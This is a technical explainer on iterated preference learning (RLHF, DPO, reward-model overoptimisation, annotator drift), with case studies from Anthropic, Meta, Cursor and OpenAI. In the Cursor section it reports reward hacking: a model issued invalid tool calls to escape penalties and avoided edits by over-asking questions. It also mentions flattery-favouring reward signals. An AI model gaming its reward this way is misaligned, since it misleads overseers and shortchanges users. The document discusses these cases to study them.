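# Iterated Preference Learning from Human Feedback and the Problem of Annotator Drift

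## What is preference learning, and why is it repeated?

Preference learning is a way of training an AI system on human comparisons. A developer shows people two answers to the same request, asks which is better, and adjusts the system to make it more likely to give answers like the ones people chose. Most well-known chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, were trained this way, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the retrained model and then training it again. The method therefore relies on human judgements made over weeks or months, and those judgements can change along with the model.

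An annotator is a person who judges model outputs for training or evaluation, and may be a crowdworker, a trained contractor or a domain expert. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution. Given a prompt x, it assigns probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y.

### What an annotator records

A preference label records that an annotator judged one answer to a prompt better than another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a typical set-up at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, and at each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two replies and continued the conversation from there. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, as a win for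 the chosen reply.

So a label carries little information. In particular, it doesn't show whether the winning answer was any good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a label may still be useful when both answers are wrong, because one is less wrong.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores, although scores would seem to yield more information. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no ready-made scoring rule. People can recognise a good backflip much more easily than they can specify one, and the same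 is true of a good paragraph.

Comparisons also give some protection against shifting standards. An annotator who becomes stricter about everything will give all answers lower scores but still rank any two the same way. Comparisons don't protect against a change in priorities, because an annotator who starts to care less about politeness and more about accuracy will reverse some rankings.

### From labels to a score

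To train on wins and losses, a developer first turns them into numbers. The usual tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score r. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time; a gap of two points gives 88%, and three points 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Elo chess ratings work the same way, and Bai and colleagues report that one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

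A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give an answer a score that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers commonly build it from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it by minimising, over all the labels,

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss on that label is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the scores to reduce it.

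A well-fitted reward model predicts how often people will prefer one answer to another, and researchers can check those predictions against people's actual choices. Bai and colleagues found that the predicted win rates matched the actual ones very closely for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, but were slightly too near 50% for a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They tested the models on answers of the same kind as the training data.

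### Training the policy

Next the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Pure maximisation gives poor results even when the score measures something sensible. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a safety score, which a policy can maximise by never answering anything. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref:

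maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt,

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The distance is based on how many times likelier each answer is under the trained policy than under the starting model. It is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the trained policy gives. A policy identical to the starting model has a distance of zero. A policy that always gives one answer, which the starting model would have given once in a thousand tries, has a distance of about 6.9. The constant β sets the penalty for each unit of distance.

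Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Their own contribution, direct preference optimisation or DPO, removes the separate reward model. For any reward, the penalised objective has an exact best policy: multiply the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

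r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The resulting loss depends only on the policy and the labels. Minimising it makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run because the policy doesn't generate text during training, but it relies on the same assumptions about people as the reward model it replaces.

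### Why one round is not enough

Training changes the policy's answers, so they become less like the ones annotators judged. Suppose the starting model writes answers of two or three paragraphs, and annotators slightly favour the longer ones. A reward model fitted to those labels may reward length. The policy then drifts towards ten-paragraph answers, which no annotator has compared, and the reward model must extrapolate to score them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting loss of accuracy a reward-model generalisation gap.

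In an early case, Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the beginning of training, and their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. If labels had been gathered throughout training, annotators could have marked those rallies down.

Such failures are examples of overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after human approval has stopped rising. Some researchers use the word only for the stage at which approval falls. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what people want.

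Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then tracked both the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, peaked and then declined. Adding a KL penalty gave no measurable gain in gold score at a given KL divergence, which suggests that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't reduce overoptimization at a given distance. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO-style methods also overoptimize, following a curve of the same form, though they used GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones.

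The number of labels limits how far a policy can safely move from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond about K = log M, further movement risks overoptimisation, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The rule closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, all between answers from the starting policy. Xiong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Training on a fixed set of labels is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the labels cover the whole space of possible answers, which is far too large to cover.

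The alternative is to collect new labels on the latest policy's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe this loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt, and annotators compare them. The developer trains a reward model on the new labels, alone or together with the old ones, and then trains a policy against it. That policy writes the answers for the next pass. A round is one pass through the loop, including any release of the new model. Iterated preference learning is preference-based training over several rounds, with fresh labels on the latest policy's outputs. Labels on the outputs of the policy now in training are called on-policy data, although Lambert notes that practitioners also use the term for answers from closely related models.

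Bai and colleagues ran such a loop for about five weeks, with a new model roughly every week. They had noticed that their reward models were worse at ranking two answers when both were good, partly because the data contained few very good answers. Collecting new labels on a better policy's answers adds more of these examples. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, overoptimisation shrank over the rounds but did not disappear.

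New labels can fix bad extrapolation, but not faulty judgements. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Another thousand labels from the same people would have reinforced that preference in the next model.

### What the formula holds fixed

The Bradley-Terry model suits tournaments because, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes, the result of a game is partly chance while a player's ability is fixed. In preference learning, the answers are the players and the reward r is their ability. Xiong and colleagues explicitly assume, as most theoretical work does, that a single ground-truth reward function r*(x, y) generates every label through the Bradley-Terry formula. This function depends on the prompt x and the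 answer y, but not on who gave the label or when.

The formula allows for random error. Annotators misread, click the wrong button, or face two answers so close that the choice could go either way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats Bradley-Terry as a model of a noisy labeller. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, so the predicted probability of choosing the higher-reward answer never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward. Such errors don't consistently favour one answer, so they average out as labels are added. Aouad and colleagues prove that their scaling rule keeps its form under Bradley-Terry noise: if every answer is compared with enough others, the one with the most wins is very nearly the best.

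Conflicting labels have other sources, which no amount of extra data washes out. Let p_i(t) be the probability that annotator i prefers answer A to answer B at time t, and let w_i(t) be the share of all labels that annotator i supplies. The expected fraction of labels in favour of A is then

Σ_i w_i(t) · p_i(t)

Random error is the scatter of individual labels around p_i(t). Disagreement means that p_i differs between annotators at the same moment because they want different things from an answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that when annotators differ, pooling their labels does not recover a neutral "human preference". The fitted score depends on whom the developer asked and how often, and DPO has the same problem.

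Feedback drift is any change over time in the label that the same output would receive. One form is annotator drift, in which p_i(t) changes, so the same annotator comes to label the same outputs differently. Another is labeller population shift, in which the weights w_i(t) change as people leave and others join, even if no individual's p_i(t) changes. New instructions to annotators can also cause feedback drift.

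A developer can't tell from label totals alone what individual annotators prefer or why the totals have changed. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 60 always choose the shorter of two answers and 40 always choose the longer. The shorter answer wins 60% of the labels, and the reward model scores it 0.41 points higher. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators each chose the shorter answer 60% of the time. If 20 of the 60 leave and are replaced by people who always choose the longer answer, the shorter answer's share falls to 40% and the longer answer is now 0.41 points ahead, though nobody has changed their mind. The totals would be the same if those 20 had stayed and changed their minds.

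Standard training cannot detect any of this. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that Bradley-Terry and DPO both treat preferences as constant over time, so a real change in the data looks like label noise, and outdated labels count as much as new ones. They replace the reward r(x, y) with one that also depends on the date, r(x, y, t).

Telling the cases apart requires labelling the same item more than once. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. Test-retest agreement is how often the same annotator gives an item the same label again later. Random error lowers test-retest agreement even when the two labels are an hour apart, while drift takes longer to appear. An anchor item is an unchanged output that annotators label again in later rounds, so any steady change in its labels must come from the labelling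 process.

When Bai and colleagues compared models much as they had in an earlier study, they found smaller gaps between the models. The main difference they named between the two comparisons was how the models sampled text. But they also acknowledged that the mix of crowdworkers might have changed, or that the workers might have come to expect more after interacting mostly with better models in the preceding period.

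## How is the loop run on a model that people are already using?

Each round begins with one model in use and ends with a decision about whether to replace it. Write π_t for the policy in use at the start of round t, and D_{t−1} for the labels from all earlier rounds. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Deploy π_t. The developer chooses who can talk to it (paid annotators, staff or the public) and whether other versions run beside it.
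2. Sample prompts x from people's conversations with it. The developer chooses which conversations to draw on and what to screen out for privacy or safety.
3. Draw two answers, y_1 and y_2, to each prompt. Both can come from π_t, or one can come from a different model.
4. Collect new labels, L_t, on those pairs. The developer chooses the annotators, the question they answer and how many of them judge each pair.
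5. Merge the new labels with the old ones, so that D_t = D_{t−1} ∪ L_t. The developer chooses how much old data to keep and how heavily to weight it.
6. Retrain the reward model on D_t, which gives r_t. The developer chooses whether to start afresh or continue from the last reward model.
7. Retrain the policy to maximise E[r_t(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), which gives a candidate, π′. The developer chooses the practice prompts, the penalty β and the reference policy π_ref.
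8. Evaluate π′ against π_t. The developer chooses the tests and who or what judges them.
9. Decide on release. If π′ passes, it becomes π_{t+1}. Otherwise π_t stays in use while the developer trains again or collects more labels.

A developer who uses DPO can skip step 6, though two of the loops below combine DPO with a reward model.

Merging each round's labels with earlier ones keeps old judgements in the training data. If each round adds 10,000 labels and the developer keeps them all, then by the tenth round 90% of the labels concern answers from earlier policies, and some may be months old. Reusing them costs almost nothing, and it does no harm as long as annotators would still give the same labels.

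### Loops that only annotators used

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model's users were the crowdworkers whom Anthropic paid to judge it. The company recruited them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and on the freelancing site Upwork. Early on, the researchers noticed that roughly 20 people were producing about 80% of the data. Each of them supplied about 4% of the labels on average, enough for one person's habits to matter. The researchers vetted these people by reading their conversations rather than checking their labels, on the theory that someone who writes well and asks interesting things will also judge well.

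Before starting the weekly loop, the team gathered 44,000 helpfulness comparisons on a model with no preference training. It gathered another 52,000 using rejection sampling, in which a model writes several candidate answers (usually 16 here) and a reward model picks the best. The loop then added 22,000 comparisons over five weeks, fewer than one in five of the final helpfulness comparisons. Each week, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old and trained a new reward model and a new policy, rather than continuing to train the previous ones.

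They also showed annotators answers from several versions of the policy at once, taken from different weeks and different points in training. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, and a choice between two nearly identical answers is of very little use for training a reward model. Mixing versions kept the pairs varied, and the same labels could also be used to compare the versions.

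Bai and colleagues trained the policy on far more prompts than annotators wrote. They took 137,000 prompts from the earlier conversations and had a language model write 369,000 more, giving it about ten good examples each time. The reward model scored the policy's answers, so this training needed no extra labels.

Meta ran a much larger version of this loop for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. They judged helpfulness and safety separately, under different guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. The first weekly batch held 5,561 comparisons. The fourteenth held 249,356, because Meta had hired more annotators and they had become quicker at the task. The last three batches supplied 45% of the 1,418,091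 comparisons, so this growth kept the pool of labels fairly recent even though Meta kept all the old ones.

Meta used these labels to train five successive versions of the chat model. It relied mostly on rejection sampling, which meant taking several answers from the latest model, keeping the one with the highest reward, and training on it. At first, Meta trained each version only on samples from the previous one. After the third version got worse at rhyming, it started adding the best samples from all earlier versions. It added a full reinforcement learning algorithm only near the end.

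Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds. Annotators again compared answers from two different models, but they could then improve the one they preferred, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one on top, so the reward model could learn from answers better than any the policy had produced. Meta trained the reward model on labels from every round but used mainly the newest batches for DPO, because their answers were most like the current policy's. It dropped pairs that annotators had rated as nearly equal.

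The prompts became harder too. Llama 2's annotators began with simple requests and moved to complex ones, and for Llama 3 Meta raised the difficulty after each round in the areas where the model lagged. This focuses paid annotation on the model's remaining weaknesses, but it makes rounds difficult to compare. Over Llama 2's 14 batches, annotators marked a rapidly growing share of preferred answers as only negligibly better. Meta's explanation, that better models produce pairs of answers that are harder to tell apart, is plausible. But annotators who had grown tired or less careful could produce the same pattern, and because every batch had new prompts and new answers, it is impossible to rule that out from the ratings alone.

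### A loop on public traffic

In all three of those loops, annotators judged conversations they had held themselves. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that also uses conversations with the public. Meta's product lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025, or roughly one a month.

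Meta aimed to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people chat. Training requires a score for each reply, which cannot be derived from how many times a person opens an app in a week. Meta therefore asked annotators which replies were more engaging, trained reward models on their choices, and then checked whether real users chatted more.

Each round starts with selecting conversations, because the product produces millions of interactions, too many to label or train on. Software first removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks. A second model then turns each remaining prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the system can group similar prompts and discard near-duplicates. Next, the team makes sure that at least 10% of the sample is opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and that no character supplies more than 3%, however popular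 it is. The team also balances language, region, conversation length and the user's apparent purpose. Annotators therefore see conversations from a deliberately selected group of users, and changes in this selection can also change the labels.

Annotation is either static or interactive. In static annotation, a person reads a finished conversation and judges the last reply or replies. In interactive annotation, the person chats with a character and judges its replies after every turn. Static annotation of real transcripts covers what the public asks for, while chatting lets annotators probe for particular faults. In one interactive task, annotators gently challenge a character to see whether it keeps to its description. They tag any reply that breaks it and write a better one if both options fail.

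Annotators rank pairs of replies, answer questions about quality, or rewrite poor replies. The questions changed as the product gained features such as image generation and as new faults appeared, but annotators were always asked whether the reply refuses a harmless request and whether it repeats a stock pattern. Before training the reward model on the pairs, the team filters out some whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model doesn't simply learn to score replies by those counts.

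Nie and colleagues train two kinds of reward model on the rankings. A pointwise model scores each reply separately, as in the Bradley-Terry set-up, and guides reinforcement learning. A pairwise model compares two replies and predicts which is better, and they use it only for evaluation. A policy that has learned to exploit errors in the pointwise model may still do badly under the pairwise model. But both models learn from the same annotators, so neither would reveal a mistake that the annotators share.

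User reactions have a smaller role. The team trained further models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment on the answer. Two of these, for replying and for the thumbs-up, agreed well with the annotators' reward model in a small study. Closer inspection turned up several biases:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
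- Thumbs-up tend to come at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and goodbyes, so the predictor favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the activity. Romantic role-play and image requests differ, for instance, and a model can predict reactions by recognising the activity without assessing the reply.
- A user who is already pleased or annoyed by earlier turns carries that mood into the rating of the latest one.

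For these reasons the team uses the two predictors only to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling, and leaves them out of the reward for reinforcement learning.

The new policy starts from the original Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate high-scoring replies to recent user messages, including replies from a larger model that Meta doesn't deploy in the product. A small amount of DPO then fixes urgent safety and style problems. The last step is reinforcement learning, which uses an algorithm called GRPO in the later versions. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and makes a reply more likely if it scores above the group's average.

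During this stage the policy writes only the next reply in a fixed transcript. Whichever model was live at the time wrote the assistant's half of that transcript, so old transcripts train the policy to continue conversations it would never have had. The transcripts therefore need to be fresh, not just the labels, and those from the latest model did better in a live test. The team also couldn't identify difficult prompts by their low average reward, because long conversations score lower whatever their quality. Choosing prompts that way gave role-play and romance four times their proper share, so the team now prefers prompts on which the policy's replies receive widely different scores.

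The offline checks come next and need no live users. They cover standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, reward-model comparisons of the new and old versions, and measures of particular faults such as preachiness, walls of text and needless refusals. Before the public launch, annotators also chatted with the old and new versions side by side. Each conversation continued from one of the two replies, chosen at random regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so that neither model benefited from a history full of its own writing. A candidate must also pass automated safety tests and a review by red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful answers. After a disappointing release, the team began treating a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning of overoptimisation.

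The final test is on the public. For seven days, typically, a random 10% of traffic goes to the new model and another 10% to the current one. The team compares two quantities:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of the share of periods in which the user engaged

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

For each measure, the lift is 100 × (new ÷ current − 1). If users of the current model are active in 20% of the periods and users of the new one in 21%, the lift in breadth is 5%. Depth leaves out everyone who stayed away, so it would rise if the new model drove off its most casual users, even if nobody chatted more. This is a good reason to report breadth and depth together.

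This A/B test doesn't depend on the annotators' standards. If annotators gradually came to favour replies that bored the public, reward-model win rates could stay high while the live test showed people chatting less. But the test measures only whether people chat, and they may chat a lot with a character that gives them poor advice. A week is also too short to show whether they will tire of it.

### Training on what users do

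Some loops also take the reward from users. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, described such a loop for its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that coding models usually practise in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is much harder. Cursor therefore releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from people's work with it, and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for serious loss of ability, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

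That speed keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a lot of data, which only a heavily used product can supply. Strictly speaking, this is reinforcement learning from behaviour rather than preference learning, because nobody compares two answers. Cursor has to infer what a programmer thought of an answer from signs such as a kept edit or an annoyed follow-up.

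Jackson and colleagues describe two cases where the inference went wrong. When the agent reads a file or runs a command, it issues a tool call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example could not be penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often appropriate, but nothing in this reward discouraged asking too much, and the model made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor changed the formula.

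Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will not put up with them. The argument has some merit, since a cheating model gets a higher score in a simulated test and no one complains. But it assumes that users' displeasure affects the reward, and in both of these cases the reward failed to capture it. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through its own monitoring.

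A live user also sees only one answer, so there is nothing to compare it with. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a system that produces more attempts to compare. It saves the state of the user's workspace before the agent begins. After the user gives feedback, the agent attempts the same task several more times in copies of that workspace, leaving the original unchanged. An unchanged copy of the starting model turns the feedback into a rubric, a list of things a good attempt should do, and scores the new attempts against it. Training then compares these attempts with one another. It leaves the user's own score out of the group average, because users' scores differ systematically from the model's and would distort it. Since every new attempt is judged by one user's feedback, any error in that feedback, such as a hasty complaint, affects how all of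 them are scored.

### Standing panels of experts

A person who asks whether a symptom is serious usually can't tell whether the answer is right, and neither can most crowdworkers. OpenAI has therefore long used a panel of doctors for health questions. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that more than 260 licensed physicians practicing in 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* later put the total above 700,000.

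That is a lot of expert attention, but at the January figures it comes to about 22 outputs per physician per week. Llama 2's annotators made roughly 640,000 comparisons in their last three weekly batches. A developer can't retrain a general assistant every week on doctors' labels, and has to reserve doctors for the outputs that other people would misjudge.

Developers can make more use of experts' limited time by having them write down their standards. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes physicians writing realistic health scenarios, with rubrics for what a strong response should do, and testing the product before release. A developer can apply a rubric to any number of later answers without going back to the doctor who wrote it. Keeping the standard fixed removes one source of drift, but the rubric becomes outdated if medical advice changes and nobody revises it.

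OpenAI says that the physicians' feedback directly informed training but does not explain how in its announcement, so the panel may supply preference labels, rubrics, general guidance or a mixture. The announcement does show that a company can keep the same kind of expert in the loop for years. Experts matter more here because OpenAI does not train its foundation models on conversations that use a person's connected medical records. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI does monitor live traffic for possible factual errors, so public use can inform its evaluation even where it cannot supply a reward. Search Engine Journal also describes an exercise in which a panel of physicians rated the model's answers above those written by other physicians. Experts can evidently still compare answers that are better than their colleagues' drafts, though they have fewer and fewer obvious errors to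 guide them.

### Whom to ask

The four sources of feedback differ in what they cost, how quickly they respond and what they are able to notice.

| Source | Cost | Speed | Judges well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Pay by the task or hour, with light vetting | About 4,400 comparisons a week in Anthropic's 2022 loop | Which of two everyday answers is clearer or more useful | Errors that take research to find |
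| Trained contractors | Pay, plus training, guidelines and quality checks | Up to 249,356 comparisons a week for Llama 2 | Whether an answer meets detailed guidelines | Whether it met the needs of the person who asked |
| Domain experts | Professional time, the scarcest of the four | About 5,800 outputs a week for OpenAI's physician panel | Accuracy and safety in their own field | What a layperson will misunderstand |
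| Users | No pay for each signal, but costly systems and the risk of a bad release | Often within an hour for Composer | Whether the answer worked for them | Errors they cannot see, and harms that appear later |

The speeds depend on the size of each task as well as who does it, and a comparison takes more reading than a click. How a developer pays people matters too. Bai and colleagues found Mechanical Turk workers much faster, but found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. When annotators pointed out that a slower model was taking up more of their time, Anthropic raised their pay, since payment by the task would otherwise have rewarded rushing.

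Meta and Cursor both had access to annotator labels and user signals, but Meta based its main reward on the labels and Cursor based its on the signals. Nie and colleagues prefer trained annotators because a developer can control the quality and make-up of their labels, whereas user signals stay noisy even after heavy filtering. Cursor prefers user signals because annotators and simulations only approximate users. Much of the difference comes from the products. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually checked that it works, or will soon find out that it doesn't, while someone who sends another message to a chatbot may be enjoying the conversation, correcting a mistake or feeling lonely.

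A source of feedback becomes less useful as a test once a developer trains on it. A high rate of thumbs-up, for example, is much weaker evidence about a model that has learned to obtain them than about one that has never trained on them. Meta gets some protection by training mainly on annotators' rankings and testing on users' behaviour, although it also ranks replies by predicted user reactions, so the two sources are not fully separate. Composer's rewards and its main live measures of quality, such as how often an edit stays in the code, both come from what users do, so a trick that wins over users for a few hours could raise both.

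## Does another round of training help, and when does it stop helping?

Anthropic's crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from its weekly loop to one trained only on earlier data. That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the weekly models had about 20% more data and better training settings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore includes a controlled test from 2022. The researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter models for helpfulness only, with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One run used only base data, meaning labels from before any rejection sampling or weekly retraining. The other used about 15,000 base comparisons, 15,000 on rejection-sampled answers and 15,000 from the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data.

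So the gain did not come just from having more labels. But only a third of the mixture came from the weekly loop. Rejection sampling had also improved the answers, and there was no third run to separate the two effects. The runs also trained on different prompts, since most of each run's prompts came from its own comparisons.

Later labels were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of held-out base comparisons, 70% of the rejection-sampled ones and 67% of those from the weekly loop. Bai and colleagues found this encouraging, because better answers are harder to tell apart. If annotators also struggle to tell them apart, though, each new label is noisier, and a later round needs more labels to make the same progress.

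### Why fresh labels teach more

Suppose the best reply to a vague medical question is to ask about symptoms first, and the starting policy does this once in a thousand replies. Of 10,000 comparisons, only about 20 will pair such a reply with an ordinary one. Once the policy asks about symptoms a tenth of the time, about 1,800 of 10,000 will. The labels then contain far more information about this habit, even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed.

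Theorists call this coverage: how well the policy that writes the answers covers what the best policy would write. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, describe each answer by a list of numerical features and measure how much those features vary. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features among policy π's answers, and let π* be the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The coverage number C is the smallest number for which

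V(π*) ≤ C · V(π)

in every direction. If C is 1, the current policy's answers vary at least as much as the best policy's in every respect. If C is 1,000, there is some respect in which they vary only a thousandth as much, and labels on them reveal little about it. A large C therefore means poor coverage.

Now let d_k be the distance between the policy's parameters and the best policy's after round k, and let n be the number of labels per round. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, Kim and colleagues prove for a simplified class of policies that

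d_{k+1}² ≤ (constant / n) · C(d_k)

where C(d) is the worst coverage number of any policy within distance d of the best one. If n is large enough for the first round to bring the policy closer, C falls, and the next n labels bring it closer still. The error then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, down to a floor that depends on n. Labels on the starting policy's answers don't have this advantage, because their coverage never improves.

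Reaching a distance ε takes about C/ε² labels if they all concern the starting policy's answers. If each round instead labels the latest policy's answers, it takes about R²/ε² or C · log(R/ε) labels, whichever is larger, where R is the greatest possible initial distance. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, a developer would need a million labels in the first case and about 39,000 in the second.

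The proof requires each round to exceed a minimum size. It also assumes that one unchanging preference function produces every label, so π* stays fixed while the policy approaches it. If annotators' standards change between rounds, π* changes too, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even if the standards stay fixed, the policy ends up matching them whether or not they are correct.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea with reward models in place of annotators. In a summarisation task, five rounds of DPO with fresh labels kept improving the policy, while repeated passes over the first round's data stopped helping early and then made it worse. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat and measured how often an automated judge preferred it to GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length. The starting model won 32.0% of the time. Three passes of DPO over its own answers raised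 this to 41.3%. The results with fresh answers in each round were:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| REBEL | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with a corrected reward | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

DPO gained 7.9 points in its first round, 3.3 in its second and 2.3 in its third, so each round helped less than the one before. Training on fresh answers did not beat making three passes over the old ones until the second round.

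REBEL, which trains a policy to match differences in reward, peaked in the third round because each round penalises distance from the previous policy instead of the original one, so the effect of the same reward accumulates. After K rounds the probability of an answer is proportional to π_0(y|x) · exp(K · r(x, y)/β). If one round triples the odds of one answer over another, five rounds multiply them by 243, and the policy eventually gives only its top-scoring answer. Kim and colleagues predicted this decline and then observed it, though the fall was less than a point. Removing from the reward what the policy had already learned fixed the problem. Since this cause is unrelated to the labels, a developer who sees a third or fourth round fail should check the reference policy before blaming the annotators.

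### Finding answers the policy rarely gives

Annotators can label only the answers they see. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2026 survey, concludes that online preference training mostly reshapes what a model already does, because it depends on answers the model produces. For example, if the model never asks about symptoms, no number of rounds will reveal that people would have liked it to ask.

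Most loops rely on the policy's randomness to produce new kinds of answer. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises this as a wasteful use of labels. The usual alternative is optimism, which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes as acting on the most favourable estimate that the data still allow. Suppose one kind of answer has an estimated reward of 3, give or take 0.5, and another has 2, give or take 2. An optimistic method scores them 3.5 and 4, so it tries the second. If annotators dislike it, its estimated reward falls and the method tries other kinds of answer.

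Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that directed exploration greatly reduced the number of labels needed. Their reward model estimates its own uncertainty, and their algorithm uses those estimates to find informative answers, updating both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary training on a fixed set of 200,000. They expect a thousandfold advantage at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond the range they tested.

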